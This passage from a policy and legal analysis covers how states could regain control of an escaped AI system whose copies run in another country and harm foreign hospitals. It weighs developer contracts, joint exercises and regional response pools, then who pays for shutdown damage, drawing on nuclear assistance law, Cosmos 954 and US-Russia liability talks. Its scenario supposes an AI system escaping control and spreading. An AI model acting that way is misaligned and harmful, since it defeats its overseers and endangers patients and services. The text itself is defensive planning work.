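All these plans are difficult because a small number of companies, most of them in the United States or China, employ the people who know the leading models best and control access to those models. Public bodies cannot easily catch up. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that Britain initially gave its AI institute £100 million for two years, which they say is less than major developers spend in a week. Most regulators have to rely on what developers choose to tell or show them.

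If the copies in B came from a closed American model, B might need help from the company that developed it. That company may want to protect its reputation, and its government can stop it from helping, as the US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed. A Chinese developer could be in a similar position. Wilkinson and colleagues believe that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights, and China would probably object to a foreign rescue team for the same reason.

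**Standing contracts.** B could pay developers now for help later, as ENISA pays security companies. The contract could specify how quickly engineers must answer, which restricted tools B's defenders may use and what the developer must disclose about a model that escapes. B would not have to negotiate a price while its hospitals were in danger. It could also sign with one American and one Chinese company, so that it could still get help during a dispute with either government.

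However, a contract cannot force a government to issue an export licence, and suing a developer that fails to help would not stop the copies. The developer might also sell the same engineers' time to twenty countries and then need those engineers itself. B should ask how many customers share the team and who gets priority. A small country has little bargaining power, so several could buy the service together, as EU members do.

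The EU's cybersecurity reserve would need different rules to help regain control of an AI system. ENISA selects companies ultimately controlled by EU countries, their nationals or certain approved foreigners. This protects sensitive networks from foreign influence, but it could exclude an American or Chinese developer whose model had escaped. A reserve for AI could let such a developer give advice while a trusted European company carried out the work.

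**Joint exercises.** In April 2026 the WHO held Polaris II, an exercise in which several countries practised sharing information and mobilising staff for a disease outbreak. The World Internet Conference recommends learning from such exercises for AI. B and D could rehearse with an invented incident and a harmless model, so neither would have to reveal real weaknesses. They would find out whether the emergency number works, whether the official who answers can approve a visit and whether their software is compatible. American and Chinese officials could take part even if they refused to share any tools.

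Practice would not give B experts it lacks, and a government that cooperates in an exercise may still refuse in a real emergency. A real system may also behave in ways nobody rehearsed. Still, exercises are cheap, and most of the mistakes Australia made in handling the Medicare breach were the kind an afternoon's practice could have exposed.

**A regional pool.** Several countries could jointly employ a team and share computing power, forensic equipment and open-weight models. Wilkinson and colleagues propose regional crisis hubs for countries that could not afford all this alone. Stauffacher (2026) also recommends regional computing centres in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, though mainly for economic development. He warns that donated hardware is useless without electricity, internet connections and engineers. A pool would therefore have to pay salaries every year, and they would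 have to be high enough to stop developers from hiring the team away.

Such a team could start work without asking Washington or Beijing, just as Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model without anyone's permission. B might also trust its neighbours more than a great power, as Myanmar's generals did when they let ASEAN lead the relief effort in 2008. However, the pool could not obtain a closed model's weights or cancel the developer's keys, and it might depend on American licences for new chips.

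A pool works best when its members rarely need it at the same time. A radiation accident usually happens in one place, so other countries can spare their experts. An AI system could spread through a region in a day, as WannaCry did through much of the world, and every member would then want the team's help at once. The members could agree to send the team first to the source of the spreading copies, but a government whose own hospitals were failing would find that very hard to accept. Help from another region might then be more useful, so pools should also make agreements with each other.

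The shared computers should also be in more than one country, because a pool that kept all its equipment in one building could lose it just when its members needed it. Stauffacher reports that strikes on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banks, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict.

A regional team would be most useful in the first hours, while B was waiting for the developer to reply. It could isolate machines, save the logs and work out which model was running. The team might be able to regain control of an open-weight model on its own. If the model was closed, it could at least tell B which company to call and give that company's engineers the evidence they need.

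## Who pays when help causes damage

If State D's engineers shut down the data centre in State B to stop the copies, the emergency will have caused three losses. The system has harmed hospitals in State C, the shutdown has harmed the data centre's other customers, and D has spent money on staff and equipment. Whoever is to blame for one of these losses may have had nothing to do with the others. The developer built the system but did not order the shutdown, and D carried out the shutdown but may not have known about the system until B asked for help. International law is reasonably clear about who pays after a breach, but much less clear about who pays when everyone has acted sensibly and somebody still loses money.

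### Whose mistake it is

Article 6 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles helps determine whether a visiting engineer's mistake is legally D's or B's. If D puts an official at B's disposal and she exercises B's governmental authority, her conduct counts as B's. The test is demanding because, according to the Commission's commentary, she must work under B's exclusive direction and not on instructions from home. The commentary suggests that a medical unit under another country's orders during an epidemic could qualify. In 1931, an arbitrator held that Britain was not responsible for the negligence of a British consul in Persia who lost some papers while temporarily running the French consulate, because he had been acting for France.

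Most assistance missions would probably fail this test, because D's team leader stays in charge of D's engineers even when B directs the work. The engineers' conduct is then still attributable to D. B's consent does not bind C, so D may be responsible to C if the shutdown breaches an obligation D owes to C. B and D could agree in writing that the engineers act for B, but their agreement would not bind C, which could point to who actually gave the orders.

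D can also share responsibility for a breach that B commits. Under Article 16, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible for its own part if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful if the helper committed it. According to the commentary, the helper must also intend to facilitate the act. Suppose B borrows D's search tool to find copies of the model and then uses it on a foreign embassy's computers. D is not responsible if it did not know about this use, but it is more likely to be responsible if its engineers notice and keep helping. Article 16 could also apply if D lent C a tool for entering B's computers without consent and C had no valid legal excuse.

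If D enters B's computers itself and successfully pleads necessity, it has not acted unlawfully, but Article 27 leaves open whether D must compensate B for material loss. In the Danube dams dispute, Hungary accepted that necessity would not have freed it from paying compensation. Arbitrators have since disagreed in cases foreign investors brought over Argentina's emergency measures during its economic crisis. One tribunal said in 2005 that Argentina would have owed compensation even if its plea had succeeded, while another decided in 2006 that the investors had to bear the losses from the period of necessity.

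D pays for its own mission unless B agrees to reimburse it or somebody else is liable. None of these articles entitles D to recover the cost of help it chose to give.

### What the nuclear convention promises the helper

A hold-harmless clause is a promise by the state receiving help to bear claims that would otherwise fall on the helper. Article 10 of the *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* contains a fairly complete one. Unless the two states agree otherwise, it applies when the help causes death, injury, or damage to property or the environment on the requesting state's territory. The requesting state must then do four things:

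- refrain from suing the assisting state or anyone acting for it;
- deal with the claims that third parties bring against them;
- bear the cost of those claims;
- compensate the helper for deaths and injuries among its staff and for lost or damaged equipment, apart from supplies meant to run out.

The protection extends to companies acting on the helper's behalf. It would cover a developer's engineers if D sent them, but presumably not if B's data centre had hired them directly. As with immunity from arrest, the requesting state may exclude its own nationals and permanent residents, so a citizen of B who works for D might have less protection than her colleagues.

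The main exception is wilful misconduct by the individuals who caused the harm. It covers an engineer who deliberately damages B's servers, but not one who carelessly types the wrong address. It is unclear from the article whether an engineer's wilful misconduct removes D's protection too, or only the engineer's.

A state may opt out of these duties entirely, or only in cases of gross negligence. Legal systems define gross negligence differently, but it roughly means failing to take precautions that almost anyone doing the job would have taken. The gross negligence exception is attractive to B, which would otherwise have to pay even for damage caused by very poor work. D may worry that a court in B will be quick to find a foreigner grossly negligent, especially if patients have died.

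An AI agreement would have to extend the clause to cover more places and more kinds of damage. Article 10 covers only damage within the requesting state's territory or another area under its control. If the shutdown disables a service that clinics in C rely on, B has made D no promise about the clinics' claims. D also bears the loss if the system uses the remote connection of D's engineers to reach and damage computers in D. Legal systems differ on whether data is property, and the article does not mention income that businesses lose while their servers are off. Lost data and lost income would be among the most common results of an AI rescue, so the agreement should name both.

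### Cosmos 954

The best-known claim for the cost of an international clean-up arose after Cosmos 954, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, crashed in Canada on 24 January 1978. Its debris fell on the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, and some could kill. The Soviet Union had not warned Canada that the satellite was coming down.

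The United States offered help within minutes, and Canada accepted at once. Later that day the Soviet ambassador offered specialists to help with the clean-up and take away the satellite's remains. Canada wanted information about the reactor instead. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) suggests that the Soviet Union may have suspected Canada of using the search partly to study the satellite, though it reports no evidence that Canada claimed substantial costs for intelligence work. An AI developer might have the same suspicion if B turned down its engineers but asked for its technical documents.

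The search and clean-up lasted until October. Canada's statement of claim, in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), gives the costs to the cent.

| | Cost to Canada | Amount claimed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January to 20 April 1978 | C$12.05 million | C$4.41 million |
| 21 April to 15 October 1978 | C$1.92 million | C$1.63 million |
| Total | C$13.97 million | C$6.04 million |
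| Soviet payment under the 1981 settlement | | C$3 million |

Canada claimed only its extra costs, not what it would have spent on the same people and equipment anyway. It also left out the cost of the American help, about $3 million. According to Schwartz and Berlin, the United States never made repayment a condition of that help, so it paid for the mission itself.

Canada's case looked strong because the 1972 space liability convention did not require it to prove fault. But Canada was claiming the costs of the search and clean-up, and the convention does not expressly say that such costs count as damage. Canada argued that the debris had damaged property by making land unusable, and that it had a duty to limit further harm. It also claimed that the satellite's mere arrival violated its sovereignty, an argument Schwartz and Berlin consider extremely weak.

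Canada presented its claim in March 1979, and negotiations did not begin for almost a year. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million in full and final settlement, without expressly accepting liability. This was just under half of the claim and about a fifth of what the operation had cost Canada. Even under a rule of strict liability, then, a victim may spend years bargaining over part of its costs. A court might have awarded a different amount, because governments settle for many reasons. An AI treaty could reduce such disputes by listing response costs as damage. B and D should also keep separate accounts from the first day so that they can prove what the emergency added to their normal spending.

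### A dispute that held up nuclear security work

Canada and the Soviet Union argued about the bill after an accident, but the United States and Russia delayed work meant to make the world safer by arguing in advance about who would pay if an accident happened.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid for projects to secure or destroy Russian weapons and nuclear material. A 1992 agreement made Russia solely liable for any damage these projects caused. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Near Liability Accord*, this applied even if somebody caused a nuclear accident deliberately. Russia never ratified the agreement and resisted the same terms elsewhere.

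*Liability and Western Nonproliferation Assistance to Russia* (Brubaker and Spector, 2003) explains why both countries' positions on liability were understandable. If the United States gave no help, a Russian reactor accident might cause, say, $50 million of damage on American territory. If it helped and became liable for the whole accident, it could owe many billions. Russia would have been liable without the help, and the help was supposed to make an accident less likely. Russia replied that foreign equipment could be defective, and in 1995 the United States had supplied a flawed computer program for tracking nuclear material. Russia also thought its facilities were safer than the Americans claimed, so in its view the help might increase the risk.

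In 2003 the United States refused to renew two programmes unless Russia accepted stricter terms on liability. One of them, on plutonium research, lapsed on 24 July. According to Kucia's *Liability Concerns Jeopardize Renewal of Nonproliferation Programs*, the Department of Energy said it would start no new projects in either programme until the two sides resolved the issue. The dispute also blocked a much larger project, in which each country was to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium. Disposal was due to begin in 2007, but by 2005 the United States did not expect the Russian plant to be finished until 2010, and construction of the American plant was also on hold. *Legal Obstacles and Opportunities*, a National Academies report by a joint American and Russian committee, said the impasse had had a "significant negative effect" on cooperation.

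The two governments signed a compromise on 15 September 2006, according to NNSA's *U.S. and Russia Sign Liability Protocol* (2006). Under the *Protocol to the Agreement between the Government of the United States* and the Russian government, Russia may not sue the United States, its contractors or their staff. It must also cover third-party claims for nuclear damage from an accident in Russia, even if the damage occurs abroad, which Article 10 of the nuclear convention does not require. The exception covers only an employee who Russia believes meant to cause harm. The two sides then have 90 days to reach an understanding. If they fail, that employee loses the protection, but the American government and the contractor keep it.

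About three years of delay therefore ended in an exception that would rarely apply. The programme also faced obstacles besides liability. Digges (2006) reported that the House of Representatives had removed its funding from the House budget proposal and that Russia wanted to burn its plutonium in a different kind of reactor. Russia suspended the plutonium agreement in 2016 and formally left it, along with the liability protocol, in October 2025. Although the United States announced in 2011 that the agreement had entered into force, IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) argues that it never did, because Russia never officially published its ratification law.

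The United States and Russia kept the compromise on intent after the dispute ended. They replaced the 1992 agreement when it expired in June 2013, according to the U.S. State Department's *New Legal Framework for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* (2013). Under the new terms, as described by Inside Defense, American staff were again immune unless Russia believed they had intended to cause harm.

B and D would have hours to agree on liability, while the United States and Russia took years to do so for projects both said they wanted. D would also have strong bargaining power while B's systems were failing, and B might accept any terms D proposed, so B has good reason to negotiate early. D does too, because a government that signed under such pressure may later refuse to honour the terms. Brubaker and Spector doubted that the one-sided agreements with Russia were enforceable.

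They also noticed that neither side's position guaranteed any money for victims. The OECD had estimated that another Chernobyl could cost up to $100 billion, and Russia, which needed outside help, probably could not have raised that much. A poor host state might similarly promise to take over every claim against D and then be unable to pay its own clinics.

### One emergency under four rules

Suppose the system does $100 million of damage to hospitals in C. D's engineers shut down the data centre at B's request, which causes another $40 million of damage to clinics and businesses in B. The mission costs D $5 million. For simplicity, assume nobody has recovered anything from the developer yet. For the last rule in the table, suppose instead that D carries out the same shutdown without B's consent and pleads necessity.

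| Rule | Who bears the $40 million? | Who bears the $5 million? | D's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | The clinics and businesses, unless they win a claim against B, D or the engineers | D | $5 million to $45 million |
| Full hold-harmless clause, with reimbursement | B, to the extent that the victims have valid claims | B | Nothing |
| The same clause with an exception for gross negligence | B after an ordinary mistake, possibly D after gross negligence | B | Nothing to $40 million |
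| Necessity | B and its people, or D if it must pay compensation | D | $5 million to $45 million |

The losses total $145 million under every rule. C's hospitals bear the $100 million whatever B and D agree, unless the hospitals can recover it from the developer or C can show that A or B breached a duty. The hold-harmless clause gives the clinics in B no new rights. If B's law gives them no claim, they bear the $40 million and the clause only protects D from lawsuits.

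Whether the gross-negligence exception applies can depend on small facts. Suppose a list in the control room shows which servers the ambulance service uses. An engineer who misreads it at four in the morning has probably made an ordinary mistake. If she never looked at it, even though the operator had offered to go through it with her, a court might call that grossly negligent, and D could owe up to $40 million. Without good records of the night, the court would have to rely on the memories of people who were tired at the time.

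Who pays also depends on where the damage occurs. If $10 million of the $40 million fell on companies in C, a clause copied from Article 10 would cover only the $30 million in B. And if D's plea of necessity failed, D would have to pay for the shutdown even if the shutdown had prevented another $300 million of damage in C.

### Suing the developer and the responders

C's hospitals would probably sue the developer before they sued any government. In most countries they would have to prove that the developer was careless or that its model was a defective product. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability makes the second route easier, because it treats software, including AI, as a product and does not require proof of fault. But it applies only to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it compensates only individuals, so it would help an injured patient but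 not the hospital. Either kind of claim is harder if somebody has modified the weights, since the developer can blame the modification. Even if a victim wins in C's courts, the developer's assets may be in A, whose courts may refuse to enforce the judgment.

The developer might pay for C's hospitals but argue that D caused the $40 million in losses. Under American law, a person who negligently injures someone is generally also liable for further injuries from normal efforts to help the victim, even if the helpers were careless. By analogy, anyone who lets a system escape should expect others to shut it down. But the businesses in B were not the system's original victims, and many courts are reluctant to compensate lost income alone.

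A clinic in B that sued D would face state immunity, under which one state's courts generally may not judge another state's official acts. Many countries make an exception for death, injury and damage to physical property on their territory. A 2004 UN convention, not yet in force because too few states have joined, limits this exception to cases where the person responsible was in the country at the time. Under that rule, the clinic might have a claim if a visiting engineer made a mistake, but not if she made it while working remotely from D.

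Private responders have no immunity unless they can share D's by acting on its behalf. A security company's contract can limit what the data centre may claim from it, but not what C's hospitals may claim. Brubaker and Spector found that Western companies often took only low-risk work in Russia because a single accident could cost them far more than they earned. Under a 2003 protocol on nuclear clean-up, printed in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad, Russia had to give contractors a letter on request confirming that it would cover claims against them. B could give an AI developer's engineers such a letter before they start, but it would protect them only up to the amount B could pay.

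American law on oil spills has a better solution. A responder who follows the official plan is not liable for damage its work causes, unless it was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. The company responsible for the spill pays instead. People can still sue the responder over deaths and injuries. Under a similar law for AI, the developer would pay for property damage from a reasonable shutdown, which seems fair if the shutdown was needed only because its model had escaped.

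### The Commission's principles on allocating loss

The International Law Commission's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* apply this idea to hazardous activities in general. The state where the activity takes place should ensure that victims abroad receive prompt and adequate compensation for significant damage. It should make the operator liable without proof of fault and require insurance or another financial guarantee. If that is not enough, the state should find additional money. It should also give foreign victims access to its courts on terms no worse than its own people have. The principles are not binding, and many governments would probably hesitate to guarantee a private company's debts.

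The principles suit the example quite well in one respect, because they count the cost of reasonable response measures as damage. If they applied, C could recover what it spent on protecting its hospitals, and D might recover its $5 million from the operator.

However, the principles define the operator as whoever is in command or control of the activity when the incident occurs, so an AI system that nobody controls would have no operator. The simplest solution is to date the incident from the escape, when the developer or the data centre still had control. The principles also let states make another person liable where appropriate, and an AI treaty should name that person in advance so that victims know whom to sue. The National Academies committee recommended a similar approach for nuclear accidents in Russia. It wanted both countries to join a convention that directs all claims to the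 operator and to the courts of the country where the accident happened.

For AI, the choice of operator would also affect whether the principles cover the $40 million, because they cover only damage outside the state where the activity takes place. If that state is A, because the developer released the model there, the clinics in B are foreign victims. If it is B, because the copies were running there, the clinics must rely on B's own law. A treaty could avoid this by covering all victims of the same incident, wherever they are.

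### Whether immunity makes helpers careless

D does not have to help, so the threat of a large claim may lead it to refuse. A $5 million mission that could end in a $40 million lawsuit is hard to justify to a finance ministry, even if a lawsuit is unlikely. Engineers who fear being sued may also wait for a lawyer's approval while the system spreads. These are strong reasons to protect helpers, and the American refusal to work in Russia without such protection suggests that governments take the risk seriously.

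The objection is that people take less care when somebody else pays for their mistakes. Suppose D could first test its shutdown command for $1 million, and the test would cut the chance of the $40 million accident from 10% to 5%, preventing $2 million of expected damage. If D has to pay for accidents, the test is worth its price. If B has promised to pay for everything, D saves $1 million by skipping the test, and B's expected loss rises by $2 million. B cannot easily guard against this, because D knows its own tools best. D might even want to try out a new tool in somebody else's data centre.

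But if the test takes three hours and the system does $1 million of damage to C's hospitals every hour, testing costs $4 million in all and is no longer worthwhile. If D is liable for accidents but not for delay, it would still run the test, because C bears the cost of waiting. Full liability can therefore make D too cautious, although full immunity can make it too careless.

On balance, D should have broad protection with a real exception for gross negligence. Fear of liability could stop a mission altogether, while D's reputation and its interest in stopping the system give it other reasons to be careful. They give it less reason to admit that its tools have a known fault. The exception in the 2006 protocol with Russia is too narrow for an AI rescue, since it covers only people who mean to do harm. B and D could add a clause with these terms:

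- B takes over claims for damage the mission causes in B, including lost data and income, and for damage abroad up to an agreed limit.
- D repays B, also up to a limit, if its staff were grossly negligent or it concealed a fault it knew about in its tools.
- A panel with one member from each state and a neutral chair decides whether the exception applies, taking into account how much time the staff had.
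- B pays injured people before it argues with D about who should bear the cost.
- Both states keep their claims against the developer.

These terms still depend on B having money. The Commission's principles suggest funds that the industry pays for, and developers could contribute to one in proportion to the computing power they use. The fund would pay victims within weeks and then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Developers would object that careful companies were paying for careless ones, although higher contributions after an incident would partly answer that. The fund would be particularly useful for open-weight models, because victims may never find out who modified the copy that harmed them.
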